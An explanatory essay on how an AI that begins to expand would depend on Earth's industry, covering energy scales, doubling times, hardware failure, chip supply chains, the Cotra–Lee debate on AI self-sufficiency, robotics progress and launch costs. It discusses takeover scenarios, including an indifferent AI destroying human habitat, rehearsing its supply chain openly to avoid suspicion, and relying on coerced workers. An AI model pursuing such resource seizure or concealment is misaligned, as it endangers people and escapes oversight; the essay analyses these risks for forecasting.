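# Earth as the Industrial Base for an AI That Begins to Expand

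## What does it mean to call Earth an AI's industrial base?

An industrial base is the mines, power plants, factories and transport that an economy uses to make other goods and to build more mines, plants and factories. Apart from satellites and a few probes, all of humanity's industrial base is on Earth. An artificial intelligence (AI) that set out to gather matter and energy on a large scale would also have its own hardware here: the data centres it runs in, the grid that powers them, and the plants that make replacement chips. Calling Earth such an AI's industrial base means that the AI must start with these facilities, wherever it intends to expand.

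People who write about such an AI disagree over how much it matters that the AI starts on Earth. Some argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would have no use for Earth's resources and would leave the planet alone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this a common view among "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want developers to build advanced AI as fast as possible. Others argue that the AI would have to start building from Earth, whatever resources space holds. Mining companies dig in Australia, although the asteroid belt holds far more metal, because trucks can reach the Australian ore. A superintelligence would find rockets easier than people do, but it would also find open-pit mines and solar farms easier.

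The best-known exchange on the subject skips the start of an AI's expansion. Yudkowsky responds to the claim that the solar system is large enough for a superintelligence to leave Earth alone. He argues that a superintelligence with no interest in people would not give up even the small fraction of sunlight that falls on Earth. His answer assumes an AI that can already enclose the Sun in collectors. Before reaching that point, the AI would have to pass through a period when it had some computers and robots but no mines off Earth.

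### The bootstrap phase

That period, the *bootstrap phase*, runs from the first AI able to direct large-scale production until industry off Earth can grow without supplies from Earth. The phase continues after the first launch and even after the first factory on the Moon. If a lunar smelter needs chips and bearings from Earth, its growth still depends on Earth's industry.

The bootstrap phase begins with a *dependent stage*, in which the AI's hardware would fail without people to mend power lines, run chip plants and drive lorries. This stage ends when the AI becomes a *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems and machines that could survive, repair themselves and multiply without people. From then until the end of the bootstrap phase, the AI still needs Earth but no longer needs people.

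An AI's industry would probably stop depending on human labour gradually, not on a single day. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides the growth of machine industry into three stages: AI directing human labourers, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology, in which machines build at the atomic scale. Forethought expects the human share of physical work to shrink gradually across the first two stages, with people keeping longest the tasks at which they have a strong comparative advantage. It also expects that a whole set of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, would probably replicate together, rather than individual robots copying themselves. An AI might therefore control millions of capable robots and still depend on people for a lubricant or lens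 that only they make.

Self-sufficiency is also different from *secure control*, which means that neither people nor rival AIs can stop the AI any longer. An AI could achieve either one first. It might have enough machines to survive without people while an army could still destroy those machines, or it might dominate governments while still depending on human electricians.

All this assumes that the AI can direct production, meaning it can plan, buy, instruct and operate at the scale of whole industries. It also assumes that more resources would help the AI achieve its aims, and that it has no existing foothold in space.

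The most important assumption is about the AI's aims, and Yudkowsky openly relies on it. His argument requires at least one superintelligence that takes all the sunlight it can get instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. He briefly defends this by pointing to commercial pressure. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count that as a failure and build another. This explains why developers might keep producing more driven systems, but it does not show that every capable AI would want to expand, and Yudkowsky himself allows that an international treaty could stop the process. The argument assumes that the AI expands, but not that it is hostile. The usual test case is an *indifferent AI*, one that gives no weight, for or against, to whether people live.

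The assumption about space could become outdated if people build mines and chip plants on the Moon before such an AI exists. The bootstrap phase would then be shorter by whatever those plants could already do unaided. For now, the machines are on Earth. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a post by the AI researcher David Dalrymple, which describes the Earth of the 2020s as holding an unprecedented store of technological "dry powder", meaning existing machines and infrastructure controlled by devices that are easy to reprogram. Dalrymple is concerned with attack, but an AI could also use the same machines and infrastructure to build.

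### Doubling times and the scale of energy

How long the bootstrap phase lasts depends heavily on one quantity. The *doubling time* is the time in which a stock of machines, or the output of an industry, becomes twice as large. Take 1,000 robots with a doubling time of one year. After one year there are 2,000, after two years 4,000, and after ten years 1,024,000. Ten doublings multiply any starting stock by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. While the doubling time stays constant, the time needed to grow from a level P₁ to a level P₂ is

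time = doubling time × log₂(P₂ / P₁)

The logarithm counts the doublings. It rises very slowly, so a huge difference in size may be only a modest difference in time.

Energy is the most convenient measure of size, since every physical process uses it. World energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or 19 terawatts. The Sun radiates about 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth intercepts 1.75 × 10¹⁷, according to the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant*. Clouds, ice and dust reflect part of this back to space. NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget* gives the share Earth absorbs as 71%, an average of 240 watts per square metre, which comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts over the whole planet.

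Nobody could turn all of that into electricity. Solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, based on a figure from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder, a physics PhD and researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

| Level | Power in watts | Multiple of human use | Doublings from human use |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy supply, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0 |
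| Solar panels on all land | 6 × 10¹⁵ | about 300 | 8 |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | about 6,000 | 13 |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.75 × 10¹⁷ | about 9,000 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.86 × 10²⁶ | about 20 trillion | 44 |

Both sides of the dispute can cite these numbers. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so the planet's share would matter little to an AI that cared only about the total energy it could eventually capture. But an AI that started with today's industry could double its energy supply eight times before it had covered the land with solar panels. For a long stretch of its growth, it would not need to go into space for more sunlight.

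Estimates of how much industry could grow on Earth differ, though less than they seem to. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, suppose that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture by a factor of about 3,000, and that solar power in space could raise it by a further factor of a billion. Their figure for Earth is roughly nine times what Binder's panels would yield, a gap of about three doublings. If industry doubled every year, it would reach Earth's limit about three years later on their estimate than on Binder's.

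Davidson and colleagues also estimate that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, and they think that share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30%. That is nearly seven doublings, and in principle an AI could complete them all without any new power plants by taking over electricity that homes and other industries use now. An AI's growth could therefore leave people with less electricity well before the world economy had grown much.

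Absorbed sunlight is also a useful reference for judging how much heat an industry releases. To keep a stable temperature, Earth must radiate the same amount of power back into space as infrared. Used energy ends up as *waste heat*, which Earth must also radiate away, so an industry that released heat comparable to the absorbed sunlight would warm the planet severely.

### From a scenario to a growth rate

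Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a well-known source for the idea that an AI's construction might kill people without any attack on them. The book describes an AI takeover in four phases, from the first research to the point at which the AI no longer needs secrecy. The AI might then attack humanity directly, but if it is sure people cannot interfere, it may not target them at all. In that case, it begins construction with nanotechnological factories and, perhaps within days or weeks, covers Earth's whole surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors, supercomputers and their cooling towers, and rocket launchers. People die because this construction destroys their habitat.

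The launchers suggest an AI that is already preparing to expand into space, and on that reading the preparations kill people. The size of the solar system doesn't protect anyone, because expanding into it is part of the reason the AI is building.

Bostrom warns readers not to dwell on the details, which are only illustrations. His general claim is that a superintelligence with no equal and no effective safeguards would probably rework Earth's resources into whatever structures best served its goals. The passage contains no calculation for "days or weeks", and that pace depends on factories nobody has built.

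*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* repeats this picture when presenting the view that an uncontrolled superintelligence would end human life. The AI might spread data centres over the planet and level cities to do so, partly because cities contain so much building material. This adds little to Bostrom's account of what could happen. It still gives no rate, so we cannot tell whether people would face the danger for a week or for a generation.

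Work on industrial growth supplies one. Estimates of how fast a fully automated economy might grow go back at least to the economist Robin Hanson in 2001. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tied these estimates much more closely to the *industrial explosion*, very fast growth of physical production once machines build the machines that do the work. Forethought compared the value of factories with the value of their annual output, and the cost of a robot with the wages it could replace. Binder, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate how quickly a fully automated economy could copy itself. Both estimated a doubling time of about a year with roughly present-day production technology.

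With a doubling time of a year, construction would be much slower than Bostrom pictures. Eight doublings, enough to go from today's energy supply to covering all land with solar panels, would take eight years, and people would live through most of it. But Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks as the technology improves, so the building could still reach Bostrom's frantic pace near the end.

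These estimates assume full automation, so they begin when machines can already do all the necessary work. The dependent stage comes mostly before that, and the estimates therefore don't show how soon an AI could do without people. They are best read as a first attempt to measure how fast machines could multiply, and Forethought presents its figures as a rough research note.

### Starting here, depending on Earth, sparing Earth

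Arguments on this subject often run together where the AI starts, how long it stays dependent on Earth, and whether it would spare Earth.

An AI with no foothold in space starts on Earth, almost by assumption. How much it would build on Earth before turning most of its effort to space is an open question, and the answer depends on what things cost in each place.

How long the AI would need Earth is an engineering question, and much of the answer depends on the *seed*, the equipment sent to a new place to start a growing industry there. Bostrom imagines that a single self-copying probe could start the settlement of a large part of the reachable universe. If a seed can be that small, the bootstrap phase might end before the AI had used much of Earth's surface. If a seed has to include chip plants and thousands of specialised machines, the phase lasts longer and takes up more of the planet.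 The deciding quantity is *closure*, the share of its own parts, by mass, that an industry can make from local materials.

Whether the AI would spare Earth depends on its aims and on how much time or resources it would lose by keeping people alive while it expands. The size of space compared with Earth gives an AI a reason to spare people only if it places at least some value on them or has some use for them. For an indifferent AI, that size may be a reason not to spare them, because the more there is to gain in space, the more the AI loses with each year of delay, and the stronger its reason to use Earth intensively and quickly in order to leave.

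A long dependence on Earth does not have to be bad for people. While an AI still needed human electricians to maintain its power supply, it would soon shut down if it let them die. Ten years later, if it had robots to repair the power lines but most of its factories were still on Earth, it would no longer have that reason to keep the electricians alive and would still want the land.

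## What would an AI still need from people at the start?

An AI that began to expand from today's hardware would need people to keep that hardware running. Losing electricity would affect it within seconds, losing repair crews within days or weeks, and losing chip plants over several years. Forecasts of when machines could do all of this work, ending the AI's dependence on people, differ by decades.

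### Which parts of the chain would fail first

Electricity is the most urgent need because grids store very little of it. Operators continuously match supply to demand, crews repair lines and clear fallen trees, and trains and pipelines bring fuel to power stations. If all this work stopped at once, large parts of the grid would probably fail within days, though this is an educated guess and some regions would last longer. Coal plants would shut down once they ran out of stored coal, while solar farms would keep producing as long as the equipment connecting them to customers still worked. Data centres have backup batteries and diesel generators, but without diesel deliveries by lorry these would power the AI for only hours or days.

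A data centre's servers turn nearly all their power into heat, and a cooling failure would force a shutdown long before any chip wore out. The everyday problem is that parts fail one at a time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta on about 32,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing). The job suffered 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78% of them. Software automatically found and removed most of the faulty servers, but those that gave wrong numbers without crashing were harder to catch. Engineers traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days.

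A faulty server still needs repair after it is removed from a job. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running through such faults, cites IBM's experience of a hardware failure rate of 2 to 5% a month, with many of the faults needing repair by the vendor. Other reported rates are much lower. *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025) quotes the data scientist David Bader as saying that about 9% of GPUs fail each year. The software engineer Sean Goedecke relays an online comment about a university cluster that lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years. The table shows how much of a stock of hardware would still work at each rate if nobody repaired or replaced anything.

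| Failure rate | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in six years (university cluster) | 96% | 83% | 69% |
| 9% a year (Bader) | 91% | 62% | 39% |
| 2% a month (IBM, low end) | 78% | 30% | 9% |
| 5% a month (IBM, high end) | 54% | 5% | under 1% |

The IBM rows are too pessimistic as a forecast because they count every fault as permanent. A technician or a capable robot could repair many servers with a memory module or cable from a dead one. But all four rows use a constant failure rate, and old hardware may fail more often.

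Companies replace their chips because the old ones stop earning money, but the old hardware "can actually run a lot longer", according to Fortune (2026). Google has said that it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full use, and Goedecke notes that as of February 2026 Amazon's cloud business had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. An AI cut off from new chips would therefore lose computing power gradually over years, and the shortage would limit its growth long before it threatened its survival.

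Making new chips is the hardest job in the chain to take over. The blogger dnhkng describes what it involves in *The Silicon Leash*. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. A chip plant that uses them costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build. Once open, it needs millions of gallons of ultrapure water a day and constant deliveries of hundreds of chemicals.

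Owning the equipment is not enough either. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and its Korean rival Samsung use the same ASML machines, yet dnhkng reports that over 90% of the chips from TSMC's 3-nanometre process worked in 2025, compared with about half of Samsung's. dnhkng attributes the gap to unwritten know-how, such as how to adjust for one tool that runs slightly hot, and concludes that a superintelligence would depend on human chipmakers for at least 10 to 20 years. The gap is good evidence that engineers find this knowledge hard to copy, but much weaker evidence for the estimate of 10 to 20 years, since an AI might learn faster than Samsung's staff.

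Failures in mining and transport would usually take longer to disrupt the data centre. Miners dig the quartz for silicon and the copper for cables, but warehouses hold stocks of both, so a closed mine might not affect the AI for months. A blocked road, however, could matter within days if a power station was waiting for a particular spare part.

### Why killing everyone would be suicide

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for forecasters. AIs would reach it if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. At first they might fit more copies onto the same chips by writing more efficient software. Later they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, print chips, and construct buildings and power plants. They would also have to cope with hazards such as geomagnetic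 storms and pollution from their own factories.

Cotra's milestone depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. Suppose an AI could run every power plant through robots, but people still did the work. If those people died, the AI might not get robots to the plants in time. Cotra expects the gap between AI being able to do the work and being set up to do it to be short, because she thinks AI companies and chipmakers will race to let AI handle every step of its own production once it can. She thinks other obstacles will delay them by no more than a couple of years.

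In 2023, the research group AI Impacts used this dependence to criticise a well-known picture of AI takeover, in which a superintelligence wins so suddenly that everyone on Earth "falls over dead within the same second". AI Impacts argued that if this happened in something like present-day society, the AI would lose too, because nobody would run the power plants or make replacement parts. It estimated that GPUs would need replacing after about five to seven years, but the engineers who knew how to make them would be dead.

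AI Impacts argues that although an AI might work out how to do all of this by itself, it could not be sure without trying, so an AI with long-term goals would be risking everything on skills it had never tested. If it practised first, people would probably notice, because making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid is far easier to detect than lying about its aims. It could try to persuade or enslave the people who have the skills, but there are many of them, and they live all over the world. An AI that had no long-term goals and didn't mind dying would have less reason to seize the world's resources.

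The argument works well against an attack launched from today's economy, but its weak point is the claim that practice would give the AI away. Companies want AI to run factories and will pay for it to learn. Samsung plans to make its plants fully or almost fully automatic by 2030, with humanoid robots on the assembly lines and AI agents as foremen, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). An AI could rehearse much of its own supply chain openly, as a commercial product, without raising suspicion.

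A commenter on the AI Impacts post agreed that an AI would need a habitable Earth for more than zero days, and thought it interesting to ask how many. But the commenter complained that the post never tried to solve the problems as the AI would, and so missed obvious ways to make them smaller.

### Could a much simpler supply chain be enough?

One such attempt is a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving a single AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip, draws power from a solar panel and controls two robots. The AI can run another copy of itself each time the robots salvage another chip and panel from an empty house, and the robots can build more robots from scrap. Solar panels last for decades, and chips might too if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. With hundreds of millions of usable chips available, the AI could spend a very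 long time learning to make its own.

It might also not need today's chip industry. People built that industry to make enormous numbers of chips cheaply, and accepted great complexity to do so. Electron-beam lithography, which draws a circuit with a focused beam of electrons, can produce finer detail than EUV with machines that are far easier to build. But the beam has to trace the pattern bit by bit, which is far too slow for a company that has to sell chips at a competitive price. An AI with no competitors could make up for the slowness by filling square kilometres of warehouses with millions of these machines.

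The usual objection is that an AI in a data centre would lose power before its robots had built anything. If the grid collapsed within days and the generators stopped within weeks, a simpler way to make chips would not help. A solar panel with its own batteries avoids this problem. One critic who had raised the objection conceded that an AI running on its own panels could rebuild a supply chain, slowly and with difficulty, but thought that the first AI able to transform the world would need more computing power than those panels could support.

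Much of the dispute depends on how many chips the AI needs. Suppose each chip draws 700 watts around the clock and a rooftop panel averages 70 watts over day and night. Each chip then needs ten panels, plus batteries. A pair of robots could probably manage that for a few chips. An AI that needed 100,000 chips, the size of the largest training job that Salpekar and colleagues discuss, would need a million panels, all wired up before the grid went down. The thought experiment's conclusion depends mostly on its assumption that the AI has human-level ability on a single chip.

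Electron beams would also replace only one step in chipmaking. A chip plant still has to purify silicon, grow crystals, and deposit and etch dozens of layers, all with equipment that breaks. The robots could wear out before they had mastered the other steps. The online post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also identifies chip plants as the main difficulty, and offers a guess that robots building robots could overcome it in around a year. But according to the post, the robots' industry would probably also need to grow as large as the whole world economy. Forethought and Binder estimate a doubling time of about a year, so the industry would take more than three years to reach that size even if it started at a tenth of it.

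A simpler supply chain makes survival without people more plausible, and existing chips would work for years, giving the AI time to build one. Trying to survive without people would still be risky. An AI that could wait until people had installed enough robots and off-grid power would have little reason to take that risk, but one that expected a rival or a shutdown might.

### Ten years or fifty?

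Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In 2026 the magazine Asterisk published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, her debate with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. They define the milestone in nearly the same way, but Lee's median forecast is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening.

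Lee reasons from machines he has covered as a reporter. Six years earlier, he had seen Starship's wheeled delivery robots, which carry lunch at four miles an hour, and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots aren't everywhere. He can't name a missing breakthrough, and suspects a mix of repair costs, human upkeep and thin profits. A humanoid robot is much harder to build. Lee doubts that any robot hand matches a person's many touch sensors and fine control of force. He worries at least as much about durability, because a human body can work for decades, while a prototype may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Even after someone builds a fully capable robot, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to make the hundred million or billion needed to replace people.

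Cotra leans towards the view that humanoid robots are of little use today because of "bad brains" rather than "bad bodies", as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make robots useful soon after they leave the factory, including robots that people have already built. She also thinks a superintelligence might bypass ordinary robots by directing laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find something like this, but thinks it might take decades.

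Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the plants running again. Cotra answers that AI companies will have trained their systems on these very tasks, because automating them is profitable, and that the systems may by then be good enough at learning to work out an unfamiliar job by trial and error.

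Lee and Cotra disagree about whether automating chip plants would pay. Lee doubts that a plant would run much faster without its staff, and if it wouldn't, automation would save some salaries and little else. Cotra argues that TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips, so making new plants easier to staff would be worth a great deal. Lee grants that more plants would be profitable, but he thinks the shortage may be of experts whose knowledge is hard to pass on, which routine automation wouldn't fix. Cotra's argument about motive is stronger, because a shortage of experts is also a reason to train AI to do their work, though that training may not succeed.

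Lee and Cotra's underlying disagreement is about the last few per cent of each job. Lee expects cheap specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of the work while a person carries parts to them, unloads self-driving lorries and fixes whatever breaks. Companies can make a lot of money that way without ever removing the last person. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks, much as language models learned essay writing, coding and conversation at about the same time.

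Lee and Cotra would therefore watch different things. Lee would focus on how many humanoids there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easily their owners can repair them. If robotics advanced quickly but factories made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would follow the quality of robot hands and the progress of general robot software. She also wants someone to record which tasks people still do across the whole chain, from TSMC to the power plants. That work has barely begun. In 2026, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving still listed the components of AI self-sufficiency among the questions it wanted to pay someone to study.

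### What robots can do in late 2026

Humanoid robots now work in factories, but mostly in trials, as Vedomosti reports, and they mostly move parts. In a ten-month trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a robot from the American company Figure picked up pieces of sheet metal and placed them for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. That is about one part every 50 seconds, for about four hours a day. BMW added safety barriers and improved the plant's 5G coverage.

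Humanoids in Chinese factories are at a similar stage. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that those at the bearing maker ZhaoFeng Mechanical succeed more than 98% of the time, but take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. According to the article, humanoids are at least eight years away from doing skilled car-plant work such as welding, painting and wiring.

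Other companies' plans for the next few years are more modest than Samsung's. Volvo's first humanoids in Ghent are learning to place parts in two fixtures, and production use is due in mid-2027, according to eWeek's *Volvo’s Humanoid Robots Get Their First Factory Assignment Ahead of 2027 Pilot*. The logistics company GXO aims to deploy up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials go well, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

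*RoboDojo* (2026) provides a fairly direct test of Cotra's question about bodies and brains. It compared ten robot-control programs on 18 tasks with real two-armed robots, including hanging up mugs, plugging in a charger and packing a backpack. The developers trained the programs on 100 demonstrations of each task. The best program completed 12.8% of its attempts, while skilled people steering the same arms by remote control completed all of theirs.

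As Cotra suspected, the bodies were good enough for these tasks but the software wasn't. However, the human operators had more than 1,500 hours of practice each and had helped record the demonstrations. The bench tasks also didn't show how the arms would hold up after a year of shifts.

Other programs have done much better on other tasks. Figure sent robots into 30 homes they had never seen, to make beds, fold towels and tidy living rooms. They finished the whole job in 56% of trials, against 9% for a version without prior training on recordings of human behaviour, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. A robot running NVIDIA's GR00T 2 had success rates of 60 to 80% on three two-handed tasks, one of which was to strike a match, light a lamp and drop the match in water, according to the hand maker ROBOTERA (2026). But general skill is still patchy. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*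 (2026) tested how well several general-purpose programs handled objects with common sense, and none had a success rate above 30% on any task. When something covered or hid the object, the rate fell below 20%.

Lee's worry about hands now looks weaker. A robot hand from the Chinese company Agilink has learned silk embroidery, including how to split a thread into its strands, and its fingertips can sense a dent of 0.08 millimetres, according to New Atlas' *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery*. His worry about durability has held up better. Boston Dynamics gave its Atlas robot a hand with only four digits, partly because each extra finger is one more thing that can break. When Tesla began producing its Optimus humanoid in October 2026, Elon Musk told investors that reliability was still a central obstacle, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*. *Tesla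 begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla is keeping this year's robots for its own tests and that customers may get theirs in 2027.

Some robots already do jobs in the AI's supply chain. At a Shanghai trade fair in autumn 2026, an AgiBot robot demonstrated how to plug in the optical modules that connect servers in AI data centres. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports that another company's system for installing memory cards already works in a local factory, and that nearly 25,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide in the first half of the year. These skills would help an AI keep its servers running, but an AI that lost its human workforce in late 2026 would also need to repair power lines after storms and service EUV machines, which are much harder jobs.

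### Needing fewer people, and less expert ones

There is a stage between today's dependence and full self-sufficiency at which an AI has the knowledge but still needs people to do the physical work. Cotra describes workers who wear cameras on their heads and follow the AI's instructions through earpieces, so they wouldn't need to understand a chip plant. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

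Parts of the arrangement already exist. At a Hyundai plant in Singapore, where robots do about half of the tasks, robot dogs followed the human workers and recorded the results of their work. An AI compared the recordings with a reference and raised an alarm if someone had made a mistake, according to Vedomosti. In homes, people still help the robots. Buyers of 1X's NEO robot can book a human expert to supervise it remotely when a task is too hard for it, Market Business News reports.

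Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would need at this stage. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee doesn't dispute it. Cotra thinks the number might fall to thousands once millions of robots are at work. Lee thinks that is far too low, because the leftover jobs are spread over the whole planet. If a robot at a Chilean mine can do 99% of the work, someone still has to be in Chile for the other 1%. People in other places still have to climb telephone poles and pull cables through crawl spaces. Lee's objection is convincing for the early part of this stage, when an AI could reduce its need for scattered workers only by simplifying its supply chain to use fewer materials from fewer places.

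The number would probably fall faster as the stage went on, because people who work under an AI's direction also teach it. Robot makers lack data more than computing power. Coefficient Giving cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for handling objects are trained with roughly 1% of the computing power used for leading AI models in other fields. A worker wearing a head camera produces the kind of data they lack. ROBOTERA describes a similar method, in which people do a job while wearing a hand device that records their movements and the force at their fingertips, and engineers then train a robot on the recordings. The same method could capture some of a chip engineer's unwritten skill, if the engineer cooperated.

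It is hard to say how much time human help would save. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to sustain itself, from self-repair to spare parts. Yamakawa asked several chatbots to rate how hard each would be to develop with people on site, with people helping remotely, and with no people. He concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century, and that human help could shorten this considerably. The estimate of a century deserves little weight because it is based on the opinions of 2024 chatbots.

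Cotra would like someone to track how the number of people an AI needs changes from year to year, because a takeover attempt looks very different when the AI needs a million people than when it needs a thousand. An AI that depends on a million workers needs most of a society to keep functioning and cooperating. If it needs only a few hundred, it could rely on a small group of people who chose to help it or were forced to.

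## Why would it use Earth's resources before those of space?

An expanding AI would use Earth's resources first because almost everything it could build in its early years would be cheaper and quicker to build on Earth. It might later do most of its building in space, and some industries could move there much sooner than others. Data centres are the most likely to move early. Several companies have begun testing them in orbit, so there are now designs and prices to evaluate.

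### What Earth already has

The simplest reason is that Earth already has the machines to extract and process its resources. An AI that needed a thousand tonnes of steel plate could order it from any of hundreds of mills and have it delivered over existing roads. Nobody runs a mine or a smelter on the Moon or an asteroid. An AI that started there would need a power supply before it could dig, and it couldn't make replacement parts from local metal until it had a working smelter.

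Some of Earth's materials are also conveniently concentrated. Copper makes up less than 0.01% of the crust, but hot water moving through rock has concentrated some of it in the deposits that companies mine, which are about a hundred times as rich. The Moon has had very little water, so it probably has few ores of this kind. People have also already refined the copper in a city's cables until it is nearly pure, and melting it down takes far less energy than extracting new copper from rock.

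Some asteroids are exceptions, since they consist mostly of iron and nickel and may hold more platinum than a typical mine. Even so, experts who met at the Colorado School of Mines concluded that bringing precious metals from asteroids to sell on Earth would not be profitable. Abbud-Madrid, who directs the school's Center for Space Resources, explains in Astronomy's *Made in space* that gold and iridium are still cheaper to mine on Earth. Asteroid mines look much better for an AI that wants metal for building in space, because it would save the cost of launching the metal from Earth.

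Repairs are also quicker on Earth. If a pump fails in a chip plant, a spare can arrive by air the next day. A spare for the Moon would need a launch and several days' flight, and one for a mine in the asteroid belt might take a year or more to arrive. The AI could send spares in advance, but it would have to make and launch those as well.

Until factories off Earth can make their own equipment, every robot and solar panel they use has to come from a factory on Earth, along with the rocket and fuel that lift it. An AI that wanted to leave quickly would therefore begin by building more on Earth.

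### The price of leaving

To stay in orbit, a satellite has to move sideways so fast that it keeps falling around Earth instead of into it. SpaceX's Starship rocket released satellites at an altitude of about 275 kilometres in November 2026, as Space.com reported in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*. The speed needed there is about 7,740 metres per second, so each kilogram has a kinetic energy of

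½ × 7,740² ≈ 30 million joules

Raising the kilogram to that height takes another 2.6 million joules. The total is about 9 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly a dollar at ordinary electricity prices. A smelter uses more energy than that to make a kilogram of aluminium.

Launch costs far more than a dollar because a rocket has to carry its own fuel and burns most of it lifting the rest. The rocket equation gives the relation:

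mass at launch / mass at the end = e^(speed gained / exhaust speed)

Reaching low orbit takes about 9.3 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and a methane engine's exhaust leaves at about 3.5. At those speeds, a single-stage rocket would reach orbit with about 7% of its launch mass, nearly all of it tanks and engines. Dropping the first stage on the way up helps, but Starship would still burn 4,500 tonnes of propellant to deliver 150 tonnes of cargo, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). That is 30 kilograms of propellant per kilogram of cargo, and the cargo is about 3% of the launch mass. The current version is designed to carry only 100 tonnes, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, the *S-1/A* (2026).

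Propellant is cheap, however, at about $900,000 a launch by Forethought's estimate. Most of the launch price covers the rocket and the work of preparing it, so the price depends mainly on how often each rocket can fly.

SpaceX, citing NASA, gives a historical average launch price of $18,500 per kilogram and credits the first Falcon 9 with cutting it to about $2,700 in 2010. Prices have risen since. The trade site New Space Economy gives Falcon 9's 2026 list price as $74 million and its maximum payload as 22,000 kilograms, which it can lift only if SpaceX doesn't recover the rocket. That is about $3,400 per kilogram. Most customers pay more per kilogram because they rarely fill a rocket to its limit, the site notes. It puts the price for small satellites that share a launch at $350,000 for the first 50 kilograms and $7,000 for each additional kilogram.

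| Launch to orbit | Dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Historical average | 18,500 |
| First Falcon 9, 2010 | 2,700 |
| Whole Falcon 9, 2026 | 3,400 or more |
| Shared Falcon 9, 2026 | 7,000 beyond the first 50 kg |
| Starship, each stage flying 10 times (Forethought's estimate) | 93 |
| Starship, each stage flying 25 times (Forethought's estimate) | 51 |
| Propellant and ground work only (Forethought's estimate) | 13 |

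The Starship figures depend on reuse that SpaceX has only partly achieved. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. After Starship's second orbital flight in November, mechanical arms at the launch site caught the upper stage for the first time, according to ČT24's *Vesmírná loď Starship se vrátila na Zemi, přistála do záchytných ramen*. The booster had come down in the sea, so SpaceX had not yet recovered both stages from one mission. The heat shield was not yet fully reusable, and engineers had to check whether the ship could fly again.

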